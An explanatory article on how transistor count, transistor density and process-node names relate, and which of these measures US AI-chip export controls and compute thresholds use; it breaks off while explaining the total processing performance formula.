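# Transistor Count, Transistor Density or Process Node: What AI Chip Controls and Compute Reporting Should Measure

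## What are transistor count, density and process node, and why would a regulator measure them?

A chip's transistor count is the number of transistors on it. Transistor density is the number in each square millimetre, and a process node is the name, such as "7 nm" or "4 nm", that a manufacturer gives to one generation of its production technology. Engineers have long used all three to describe progress in chipmaking. Governments adopted them when they began to treat the chips that train and run AI models as strategic goods. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, has restricted the sale of these chips abroad. Since November 2026 it has also required a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US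 arms embargo.

Rules like these need a threshold, usually a numerical one. Exporters, factories and data-centre operators then have to calculate the matching figure for their own goods. The threshold could be based on transistor count, density, node or arithmetic performance, which is the number of calculations a chip can do in a second. These measures can rank the same chips in different orders.

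### From wafer to package

A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on and off. A handful of them make a logic gate, and gates make the units that add, multiply and store numbers. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so designers of AI processors use much of the chip's area for that arithmetic and for the memory that feeds it. Most AI processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for drawing images.

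Most companies that design these chips send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, made all four of the chips compared below. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the process. The designer exports the finished layout as a file of several gigabytes, which the foundry uses to produce masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit. Wafers, thin round slices of silicon, then go through thousands of steps over three to four months in the factory. The finished wafer is normally cut into pieces, and each piece that carries a complete circuit is called a die.

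A bare die is fragile and has no external connections, so the foundry or a contractor mounts it on a base, wires it, encloses it and tests it. The finished component is called a package, and the contractor is called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company. US export rules address both OSATs and foundries, which they call "front-end fabricators".

The printing step limits the size of a die. A lithography machine exposes one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and its optics can cover a field of about 26 by 33 mm. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after another word for the mask. Readly (2024) puts the maximum at around 858 mm² and treats any die above 800 mm² as effectively at the limit. The largest GPUs have been at this limit for years, so a designer who wants more transistors than one such die can hold must wait for a denser process or use more than one die.

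Designers now routinely place several dies in one package and connect them closely enough to work as a single processor. A die made to be combined in this way is called a chiplet. NVIDIA's B200 contains two dies joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. All About Circuits observed at its launch that reticle limits had been a major obstacle until recently, and that fast links of this kind removed it. Wong and colleagues count 320 billion transistors in AMD's MI455X, spread across 12 logic dies, some stacked on top of others. AMD makes some of those dies on a 2 nm process and others on a 3 nm process, so the chip has no single process node.

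AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertical stacks of memory dies, right beside the processor die. The main version of NVIDIA's H100 has five such stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes altogether. The 80 billion transistors that NVIDIA (2022) advertises for the H100 are only those on the processor die, although the memory dies contain a great many too. Any law that uses a transistor count therefore has to specify whether the count includes memory.

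### Count, density and area

One identity connects the quantities. For a package with several dies, where *d* is the density of each die and *A* its area,

transistor count = d₁A₁ + d₂A₂ + … + dₙAₙ

For a chip with a single die, transistor count equals density times area. Density here means achieved density, which is the finished chip's transistor count divided by its die area, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). The identity is therefore true by definition, and it is mainly useful to someone who doesn't already have the count. A foundry can measure a die's area exactly and knows the density its process can reach, so it can estimate how many transistors a customer's chip contains. The estimate will differ from the true count because a process reaches its peak density in standard logic cells, and the average density across a whole chip is different.

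A chip's transistor count is its transistor density multiplied by its die area. NVIDIA (2020) gives the A100 54.2 billion transistors on an 826 mm² die, or 65.6 million transistors per mm² (MTr/mm²). The H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion on a slightly smaller die of 814 mm², which raises the density to 98.3 MTr/mm².

NVIDIA has not published an exact area for the B200, but its figures put the chip's density between 121 and 130 MTr/mm². *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) reports 208 billion transistors on more than 1,600 mm², in two dies that are each at the reticle limit. Two dies at that limit cannot exceed 1,716 mm² together.

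The fourth chip, made by the California company Cerebras, is a single large square cut from a wafer. Cerebras keeps the square whole instead of sawing it into separate dies, and runs wiring across the boundaries where a saw would normally cut. Cerebras (2024) gives 4 trillion transistors for the third version, the WSE-3, but no area. Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* gives the area as 46,225 mm², which agrees with the edge length of 21.5 cm in The Decoder's *Cerebras WSE-3 enables AI models to be ten times larger than GPT-4*. A square this size is about the largest that a round 300 mm wafer can yield.

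| Chip | TSMC process | Transistors (billions) | Silicon area (mm²) | Achieved density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | N7 | 54.2 | 826 | 65.6 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 4N | 80 | 814 | 98.3 |
| NVIDIA B200 (two dies) | 4NP | 208 | 1,600 to 1,716 | 121 to 130 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 46,225 | 86.5 |

The WSE-3 has fifty times as many transistors as the H100 but packs them less tightly. Cerebras's figure of 4 trillion is a round number, but rounding cannot explain the difference in density, since a chip of the same area would hold more than 4.5 trillion transistors at the H100's density. The WSE-3 has by far the highest transistor count in the table but ranks third in density.

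An older pair of chips is a starker example. Lecture notes by Baas, at the University of California, Davis, compare the first Cerebras chip, which had 1.2 trillion transistors on 46,225 mm², with the largest GPU of its day, which had 21.1 billion on 815 mm². Dividing each count by its area gives about 26 MTr/mm² for both chips. The Cerebras chip had about 57 times as many transistors because it was about 57 times as large.

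Cerebras kept the same area for its next two chips. The second had 2.6 trillion transistors and the third has 4 trillion, a little more than three times as many as the first, so all of that increase came from higher density.

Transistor count and density also rose together in NVIDIA's GPUs until recently, because the reticle limit kept its largest dies nearly the same size. Both rose by a factor of 3.8 between the V100, that 815 mm² GPU, and the H100. A regulator could have used either measure in those years and set much the same threshold. The B200 broke this pattern by putting two dies in one package. It has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, but density accounts for a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3, and the second die accounts for the rest. The more dies designers put in a package, the less its transistor count indicates about how any one of them was made.

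### What a regulator might want to know

Three different concerns lie behind the rules, and officials do not always keep them apart.

A government may want to know how advanced a factory is, for example to keep a rival from producing modern chips at home. A rule with that aim has to identify factories, or the machines and materials going into them, by what they can make. Transistor density and structure are both directly relevant. Newer processes use non-planar transistors, in which the channel that carries the current rises from the surface or has the gate wrapped around it. The node name is a convenient label for a manufacturing generation, though it no longer states a physical dimension. Transistor count is a poor guide because it would rate the factory that made the WSE-3 as fifty times as advanced as the one that made the H100, even though TSMC made both chips on closely related processes.

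A regulator may instead be concerned with how capable a chip is, meaning how much useful work it can do for whoever buys it. Transistors do the arithmetic, but their count, density and process node are only loosely related to capability, even among chips that use the same die. NVIDIA's H100 die contains 144 processing blocks. The company sold one version with 132 of them active and another, on a plug-in card, with 114. All three measures are identical for the two versions, but NVIDIA's preliminary figures for 16-bit arithmetic were 1,000 trillion operations a second for the first and 800 trillion for the second, which makes the first a quarter faster.

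For that reason the US thresholds for finished chips are based mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate of calculation weighted by the length of the numbers involved. BIS also considers memory. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the agency reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Neither figure depends on the chip's transistor count.

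Transistor count still has a place in the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry due diligence rule, focuses on the firms that make and package chips. These firms may not know what a customer's chip is for or how fast it will run, but they know its area and the process used to make it. The rule presumes that advanced logic chips fall under the strictest controls, and an estimated count below 30 billion transistors is part of one way to rebut that presumption. The rule uses the count as a proxy for capability because these firms can assess the physical chip more easily than its performance.

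Finally, a regulator may care less about any single chip than about how much computing power someone holds. A large stock of older chips can provide more computing power than a small stock of new ones. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 at 1,000 trillion, so 10,000 A100s have about three times the capacity of 1,000 H100s. Descriptions of individual chips don't reveal this total, so the regulator would also need an inventory and a common unit for adding up different chips.

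Remote access makes it matter who uses chips as well as who owns them, since a company can rent computing power in a country where it owns no hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to close this gap in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the new licence requirement as a "logical extension of existing controls", which already covered shipments to the same companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. The same rule narrows the ways foundries and packaging firms can overcome the presumption about advanced logic chips, so it relies on summed arithmetic performance for data centres and on a transistor estimate for factories.

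A measure that suits one of these concerns may not suit another. A regulator can use density to judge how advanced a chip factory is, but needs another measure, such as aggregate TPP, to judge the size of a data centre. Aggregate TPP doesn't show who could have made the chips. Whether one measure could serve every concern depends on how the measures work when applied to real chips and to the wording of the rules. The main US rules already differ in what they count.

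| US rule | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chip factories (from October 2022) | Process node, or use of non-planar transistors |
| Control-list entry 3A090 for AI chips (as revised in October 2023) | TPP, and TPP per unit of die area |
| Foundry due diligence rule (January 2025, amended 2026) | Process node, or use of non-planar transistors; estimated transistors per package |
| Licence review for China and Macau (January 2026) | TPP and total memory bandwidth |
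| Data-centre rule (November 2026) | Aggregate TPP |

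## How do engineers measure density, and what does a node name mean?

Two of the US rules listed above use the process node, and the foundry due diligence rule also relies on a transistor count that a foundry estimates from the density of its process. The semiconductor industry has no binding definition of process node or density. Each manufacturer picks its own node names, and the density of a process depends on which circuits an engineer measures.

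Apple announced its newest phone processor, the A20 Pro, in September 2026 as a product of 2-nanometre technology. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* explains that "2-nanometre" is the label of a process generation. On TSMC's 2 nm process, the gates of neighbouring transistors are 48 nm apart.

### How the names came apart from the dimensions

Through the 1970s and 1980s, a node name referred to two physical dimensions that happened to be about equal. The gate length was the length of a transistor's channel, the path for current that the gate opens and closes. The metal half-pitch was half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* describes how engineers shrank both by about 30% in each generation. Shrinking a rectangle's sides to 0.7 of their length leaves 0.49 of its area, so each generation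 fitted roughly twice as many transistors into the same space. The numbers in node names shrank by the same factor, from 90 nm to 65, 45 and 32.

The two dimensions separated in the mid-1990s. A shorter gate switches faster, so chipmakers shortened gates more aggressively than other features, and transistors of the 130 nm generation had gates of about 70 nm. In the 2000s, heat and leaking current made it hard to keep shortening gates at that pace. Engineers turned to other improvements, such as straining the silicon so that charge moved through it more easily, and gate lengths shrank more slowly than the node numbers. Intel's 22 nm process of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and fins 8 nm wide. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who led the industry's shared technology roadmap, told Moore that the node number had by then "absolutely no meaning". For the 7 nm generation, IEEE Spectrum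 gives a gate length of 15 nm.

Each new node name still implied a doubling of density, but that became less reliable too. In 2017, Bohr complained in *Let's clear up the node naming mess* that some companies had moved to a smaller number with little or no increase in density. TSMC's 16 nm process seems to have been an example. It introduced non-planar transistors but, according to the analysis site Angstronomics, was only slightly denser than the planar process before it.

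Density can also fall while the node name stays the same. WikiChip, an online reference work, gives 44.67 MTr/mm² for Intel's first 14 nm process and 37.22 MTr/mm² for a later version called 14++, a drop of 17%.

### What sets the area of a logic cell

Designers rarely draw transistors one at a time. They work from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small circuits, and place these cells side by side in long rows. Three dimensions largely determine how much area a cell takes up:

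- The contacted gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, with room for an electrical contact between them. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches.
- The metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next in the finest layers of wiring.
- The cell height is the height of the row. It depends on the metal pitch and on how many wires, or tracks, run across the cell. The dense cells of TSMC's 5 nm process have six tracks at a pitch of 35 nm, which makes them 210 nm high.

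For many years engineers compared processes by multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch. In 2020 Gargini proposed a variant that would replace the node name with the two pitches and the number of transistor layers, or tiers. The roadmap's 5 nm generation would have become G48M36T1, meaning a 48 nm gate pitch, a 36 nm metal pitch and one tier.

Much of what engineers now do to save space does not show up in the pitches. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* explains that manufacturers began removing tracks to make cells shorter, which leaves the metal pitch unchanged. They also moved contacts directly on top of the gate to save height, and put one inactive gate between neighbouring cells instead of two to save width.

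A single pitch can be misleading, as a comparison from June 2026 shows. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on a process called N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reported a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nm, against 36 nm in the Panther Lake processors that Intel makes on its far newer 18A process, and called the comparison true but cherry-picked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, the same teardown put N+3 at 113.4 MTr/mm², which is 38% below Intel's densest 18A cells. Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, so the wires on the front can sit further apart. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* mistook the 10% tighter pitch for a 10% higher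 transistor density, and so ranked the two processes in the wrong order.

### Bohr's formula

Bohr was Intel's director of process architecture and integration when he proposed a measure based on whole cells. He chose two that appear in practically every design. One is a two-input NAND gate, a simple logic gate with four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing the chip. The formula is

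density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

The weights are meant to reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in a typical design.

Intel's 10 nm process had a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 272 nm. Its NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, so the area is 162 × 272 nm, or 0.0441 square micrometres (µm²). Four transistors in that area come to 90.8 per µm², which is the same as 90.8 million per mm². For the flip-flop, Angstronomics uses 32 transistors in a width of 19 gate pitches, which gives 114.7 MTr/mm². The weighted sum is

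0.6 × 90.8 + 0.4 × 114.7 = 100.3 MTr/mm²

Intel reported 100.8 MTr/mm². WikiChip Fuse used a higher density for Intel's flip-flop, about 121 MTr/mm², and calculated 102.9. The differences are small, but they come from the flip-flop, whose layout varies more between processes than the NAND gate's does.

With Angstronomics' cell widths, the formula simplifies to a density of about 1.474 ÷ (*G* × *H*) MTr/mm², where *G* is the gate pitch and *H* is the cell height, both in micrometres. Anyone who can measure those two lengths can therefore estimate the density of a process without help from the manufacturer. The formula needs a correction for older processes that put two inactive gates between cells, because each cell is one gate pitch wider. TSMC's 7 nm process is one of these, and Angstronomics calculates 90.6 MTr/mm² for it.

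That result helps explain why Intel wanted a new measure. By Bohr's formula, Intel's "10 nm" process was about 11% denser than TSMC's "7 nm", yet a customer going by the names would have placed Intel a generation behind. In 2021 Intel gave up the argument and renamed its processes to line up with its competitors'. The names still don't match density exactly, since Samsung's 4 nm process, at 136.5 MTr/mm², is very slightly less dense than TSMC's 5 nm.

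Bohr's proposal also suited Intel because it left memory cell size out of the headline figure. WikiChip Fuse noted that Intel's process did well on logic but was considerably behind its rivals for chips with large on-chip memories. Bohr did ask manufacturers to publish the size of their memory cells next to the logic density, so he was not hiding the weakness. Independent analysts have since adopted the formula, and an AMD engineer, Kevin Gillespie, told Moore that AMD used something similar internally.

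### Memory cells

Processors keep the data they need most often in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the same die. An SRAM cell holds one bit and normally has six transistors. Designers repeat the cell millions of times in a regular grid with very little wiring, so SRAM packs more tightly than logic, and fine metal pitch doesn't limit it in the same way. The proportion of SRAM also differs greatly from chip to chip. A combined density figure for SRAM and logic would depend on the designer's choices as much as on the factory, so Bohr wanted the two reported separately.

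Cell size can itself overstate density. TSMC's 5 nm cell measures 0.021 µm², and six transistors in that area come to 286 MTr/mm², which Moore gives as the highest logic density anyone had reported by 2020. But a working memory also needs circuits to select cells and read them out. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, calculated this overhead for TSMC's 7 nm process. A square millimetre of memory there holds 25 million bits at 0.027 µm² per cell, so the cells fill only 67.5% of the area.

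SRAM has shrunk much more slowly than logic in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* puts the SRAM density of Intel's 18A about equal to that of TSMC's 5 nm process and of N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process. TSMC's SRAM density therefore hardly changed between those two generations, while Angstronomics estimates that the density of its densest logic rose from 137.6 to 215 MTr/mm². The SRAM cell shrank again at 2 nm, to about 0.0175 µm².

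As a result, logic has caught up with memory in density. At 7 nm, TSMC's memory arrays held 150 million cell transistors per mm², compared with 90.6 million for its densest logic. At 2 nm, the arrays hold about 228 million, and estimates for the densest logic start at about 236 million. A large on-chip memory therefore raised a chip's achieved density much more at 7 nm than it does at 2 nm.

### A proposal to report three densities

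In April 2020 a group of device engineers, including H.-S. Philip Wong of Stanford University and three of the inventors of the FinFET, proposed that the industry replace the node name with three numbers. IEEE Spectrum lists them as the densities per mm² of logic transistors, main memory cells and connections between logic and memory. The group wrote the best values at the time as [38M, 383M, 12K], meaning 38 million logic transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 connections.

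Connection density reflects packaging, because logic and main memory usually sit on separate dies and the figure depends on how closely the manufacturer can join them. It has risen in jumps as new packaging methods arrived, and the value of 12,000 comes from a TSMC technique for stacking dies. The HBM stacks beside an AI processor would raise a chip's connection density without affecting the logic density of the processor die.

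Wong and his co-authors wanted a change because they worried that node names counting down towards zero made the field look finished, and that students were staying away from it. The numbers they proposed rise with progress and have no natural end. Wong was a vice president at TSMC at the time, so both this proposal and Bohr's came partly from people with a manufacturer's interest in how the industry measures progress.

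The group did not specify how to measure logic density. Moore's article, published only months later, gives the best combination as [260M, 200M, 12K], so the logic figure had grown nearly sevenfold and the memory figure had almost halved. Technology doesn't change that fast, and without an agreed method, people can report very different numbers for the same three measures.

Other engineers doubted that any such scheme would be enough. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Moore that an imperfect measure everyone accepted would be better than node names, but that no single number could describe a process. Brian Cline of Arm, which designs processor cores for other companies, said that graphics chips, general-purpose processors and neural-network chips contain such different proportions of logic and SRAM that a single logic density figure would not work for all of them.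 Arm had given up looking for such a figure and instead measured blocks of finished designs.

The proposal does settle how to count stacked circuits, which a regulator would also have to decide. It counts every transistor above a given square millimetre, however many layers there are. TechSoda reports that Huawei plans to stack layers of 7 nm-class silicon and aims for an "equivalent" density of 295 MTr/mm². Counted this way, two layers at the 113.4 MTr/mm² of SMIC's N+3 process would already reach about 227 MTr/mm², even though SMIC would make each layer with its existing technology.

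### One process, several densities

A foundry usually offers more than one cell library for each process. High-density cells are short, which saves area and power. High-performance cells are taller, which leaves room for wider or additional channels that carry more current and switch faster. The table shows densities calculated with Bohr's formula for both kinds. The dimensions for the 5 nm process come from Angstronomics, and those for 18A come from Tom's Hardware. Those for TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, come from a contributor to Nenni's *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, a discussion thread on the industry site SemiWiki.

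| Process and library | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density by Bohr's formula (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm, high density | 51 | 210 | 137.6 |
| TSMC 5 nm, high performance | 57 | 280 | 92.3 |
| Intel 18A, high density | 50 | 160 | 184 |
| Intel 18A, high performance | 50 | 180 | 164 |
| TSMC 2 nm, high density | 48 | 130 | 236 |
| TSMC 2 nm, high performance | 48 | 156 | 197 |

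TSMC's dense 5 nm cells hold almost 50% more transistors per mm² than its fast 5 nm cells, which are barely denser than the dense cells of the 7 nm generation. Designers can also mix fast and dense cells on one die. Qualcomm did this in a phone processor, using the taller, faster cells for a single fast core and the shorter, denser cells elsewhere.

Every finished chip has some area that isn't filled with tightly packed logic cells. Wires need room to reach the cells, so designers leave gaps in the rows. They also space out the parts that run hottest, and put margins between logic and SRAM. Analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as those entering and leaving the chip, shrink little from one generation to the next. The gaps depend on the wiring as well as the size of the cells. Intel (2026) reports that moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer reduced the area of a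 block of logic by 6 to 11%.

TSMC allows for some of this in its "chip density" figure, which assumes a die with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* gives N2 a chip density 1.15 times that of N3E, and a gain of up to 20% for logic alone. These figures are consistent if logic and SRAM both become 1.2 times as dense and the analogue part doesn't shrink. The same design then needs 0.5/1.2 + 0.3/1.2 + 0.2 = 0.87 of its former area, and 1/0.87 = 1.15.

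How close a chip comes to its process's peak density varies with the kind of chip. Apple's A14 phone processor has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm² of TSMC's 5 nm process, or 134 MTr/mm², which is 97% of the peak. Large AI processors seem to fall well short of their process's peak. NVIDIA's H100, on a closely related process, reaches 98.3 MTr/mm², or about 71% of the 5 nm peak. The A100 reaches 72% of the peak of TSMC's 7 nm process, and the Cerebras WSE-3 reaches only about 63% of the 5 nm peak.

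Multiplying peak density by die area therefore overestimates the transistor count of such a chip. For the H100, 137.6 MTr/mm² times 814 mm² gives 112 billion transistors, 40% more than the 80 billion that NVIDIA advertises. The same calculation for the A14 would be wrong by less than 3%. A legal definition of density has to specify which of the two kinds it means, as the US foundry rule does.

### The dispute over TSMC's 5 nm process

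For some years, most of the industry had the wrong density figure for TSMC's 5 nm process, then the most advanced in the world. TSMC announced that the process offered about 1.8 times the logic density of its 7 nm process, but published no cell dimensions. Journalists and analysts multiplied the known 7 nm density by this ratio and got 171 MTr/mm². ASML, which makes TSMC's lithography machines, showed a figure above 180.

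Phone processors had usually come close to the calculated logic density of their process, but Apple's A14 reached only 134 MTr/mm², compared with a calculated 171, and later chips also fell short. Angstronomics then measured the cells in electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 from the firm System Plus Consulting. The cells were 210 nm high with a gate pitch of 51 nm, which gives 137.6 MTr/mm². A density of 171 would have required a height of about 180 nm and a pitch of 48 nm. The widely used figure was therefore 24% too high, and density had actually improved over 7 nm by a factor of 1.52.

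TSMC instead based its ratio on the area of a complete Arm processor core on the two processes. Designers can make such a core smaller and slower or larger and faster, so TSMC could choose which combination of area and speed to compare on each process. Angstronomics concedes that a whole core is in some ways a more realistic test than two standard cells, because it includes the effects of wiring. The mistake was to multiply a ratio of core areas by a density that came from cells.

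### Figures for the 2 nm generation

Density estimates also differ for the newest processes. In *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, Martins and Kobylinska cite estimates by TechInsights, a Canadian reverse-engineering firm, of about 313 MTr/mm² for TSMC's N2, 238 for Intel's 18A and 231 for Samsung's SF2. They warn that such figures depend on the assumed mix of cells. TechInsights' estimates are about 30% higher than those from Bohr's formula, which gives 236 for N2 and 184 for 18A.

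Jones, who made the TechInsights comparison, explained the firm's method in February 2025. TSMC's technical paper on N2 contained no pitches or SRAM cell size. TechInsights had measured TSMC's and Samsung's previous-generation processes, so it scaled those results by the improvements each company had announced. For Intel, it used its own pitch estimates.

Intel has since published a gate pitch of 50 nm and cell heights of 180 and 160 nm for 18A. Bohr's formula gives 184 MTr/mm² for the 160 nm cells, and reaching 238 at that pitch would require cells only 124 nm high. Two other facts support the lower figure. The 38% gap in SemiAnalysis's teardown implies about 183 MTr/mm² for the dense 18A cells, and Intel advertises 1.3 times the chip density of its previous process, Intel 3, whose dense cells come to 140 by the formula. Unless TechInsights had a denser library or a different set of cells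 in mind, 184 is the better number for 18A.

N2's density is still uncertain. The 130 nm cell height in the SemiWiki thread does not come from a TSMC publication, and it would make N2's logic only 10% denser than N3E's, while TSMC claims up to 20%. The uncertainty matters in practice because a die would reach 30 billion transistors, the figure in the US foundry rule, at 127 mm² if the density is 236 MTr/mm² but at 96 mm² if it is 313 MTr/mm². Both sets of estimates put N2 well ahead of 18A, so the ranking of the two is much more certain than their exact densities.

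### How outsiders check density

Reverse engineers buy a product, take the die out of its package and examine it under electron microscopes. A scanning microscope produces images of a surface or a cut edge, and a transmission microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Process Analysis* (2026) used both on Intel's 18A chip and also analyzed its materials. An analyst can use the scale bar in an image to measure the gate pitch and cell height, then put them into Bohr's formula.

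For some manufacturers, physical measurements of their chips are the main public evidence about their technology. When Huawei released the Kirin 9030, observers disagreed over whether SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of its existing one, and SMIC had published no roadmap to settle the question. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* uses physical measurements to identify the process as N+3, a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology still well short of commercial 5 nm processes. SemiAnalysis's density figure of 113.4 MTr/mm² agrees with this, since it is just above the 107.7 of TSMC's 6 nm process and well below the 137.6 of its 5 nm process.

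Measuring the density of actual circuits takes more work, because analysts must identify the cells and reconstruct their wiring. In its study of Apple's A19 Pro, TechInsights fully examined one area of a processor core and checked three other sites only for dummy cells, which fill space and do no computing. TechInsights' *Summary* (2026) states that the extracted standard cells covered about 70% of the area analysed in that block. Such analysis can expose a wrong figure for a process, as it did at 5 nm, but it samples a tiny part of the die and does not yield a transistor count for the whole chip.

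### Where published transistor counts come from

Companies report their own transistor counts, such as 80 billion for the H100. A chip's designer can easily count the transistors because the design files list every one. But the industry has no common rule for what to include, and companies seldom explain how they counted.

Transistor counts can differ depending on whether they come from the circuit diagram or the silicon. To get a stronger switch, designers often give a transistor two gate fingers side by side. A circuit diagram may show this as one transistor, while the silicon contains two. Angstronomics found that TSMC's 5 nm process does not cut the silicon between neighbouring cells, but places an extra gate between them and wires it so that it always stays off. That gate still forms physical transistors. A two-input NAND cell has two working gates, each controlling two transistors,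 and shares one always-off gate with its neighbour. A count from the circuit diagram gives four transistors, and a count from the silicon would give six.

Dummy cells raise the same question on a larger scale, and the treatment of dummy transistors is now disputed under the US foundry rule. A company probably counts transistors the same way across its own chips, but comparisons between companies carry an error of unknown size. So does any achieved density calculated from an advertised count.

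## What do the performance thresholds for AI chips count?

The US controls on finished AI chips avoid the problem of how to count transistors. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which an exporter can usually calculate from the arithmetic rate on a chip's data sheet. In 2023 BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. Despite the similar name, it does not measure transistor density, and process technology enters the calculation only through the definition of die area.

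### Earlier controls on computers and programmable chips

Governments limited computer exports by arithmetic speed long before AI chips existed. In the 1990s the US measure was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a peak rate that gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. Ordinary commercial processors kept reaching the limits, so the US government raised them repeatedly. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long.

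The APP limit has also risen. A commenter in 2022 or 2023 put the limit for computers at 29 weighted teraflops, the unit of APP, expected it to rise to 70 soon, and asked how it fitted with the new limit for AI chips (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2023). BIS replied that APP describes the combined performance of several chips, while the AI chip threshold applies to a single chip.

APP would also be a poor guide to AI chips because it ignores operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which are most of what these chips do. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks work well with 16-bit or even 8-bit ones, so designers have made AI chips faster at these shorter formats. NVIDIA's H100 performs roughly fifteen times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones.

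US export controls once used a measure close to a transistor count. Field-programmable chips contain general-purpose circuits that customers configure after buying them, and until 2013 one of the limits on exporting them was a "system gate count". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013), which brought US rules into line with a 41-country export-control agreement, dropped this count as "arbitrary and problematic". It instead set a limit of 200 gigabits a second on a chip's peak rate for sending data over its fast serial links.

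A programmable chip has no fixed set of logic gates, so its system gate count was the manufacturer's estimate of how large a conventional circuit a customer could reproduce on it. That estimate depended on assumptions about the mix of logic and memory. Manufacturers lacked a common method for counting either system gates or transistors, but the problem is worse for system gates because a finished chip has a definite number of transistors.

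### The October 2022 test

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created control-list entry 3A090 for advanced chips. BIS wanted to keep China from using them for surveillance or for military purposes such as weapons design. Exporters needed a licence to send the listed chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse one.

A chip came under 3A090 only if it met two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's rate in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length of the operation. The second was for communication with other chips. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the chip had to have, or be programmable to have, a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second over all its inputs and outputs, excluding traffic to and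 from volatile memory, which includes HBM.

The communication limit reflected how companies train large models. They divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Fast chips with slow links spend part of their time waiting for data.

NVIDIA's A100 only just reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA therefore needed to change very little to sell a version in China, the A800, which had the same arithmetic rate but links that carried 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, also had 400-gigabyte links and kept the H100's full 16-bit arithmetic rate. The limit covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600, so a software restriction that customers could undo would not have been enough.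 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that chip designers disabled interconnect channels and computing cores to make versions like the A800 and H800.

A year later BIS concluded that the controls were too easy to avoid, because some chips outside them offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside. In October 2023 it rewrote 3A090 without the transfer-rate limit, so a chip with a score of 4,800 now came under the controls however slow its links were. That change alone was enough to cover the A800 and H800. In the same document, BIS replied to one comment that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the revised entry contains no such limit.

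### Total processing performance

Commenters on the 2022 score complained that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. AI chips spend most of their time on multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a third. Counting each step as two operations gives the A100 its score of 4,992, but counting it as one would give 2,496, about half the threshold.

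BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and worked with its technical advisory committee on a new one. It considered a guide for practitioners but decided that simpler legal text would be better. The result was TPP. The version of 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025 gives the formula as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

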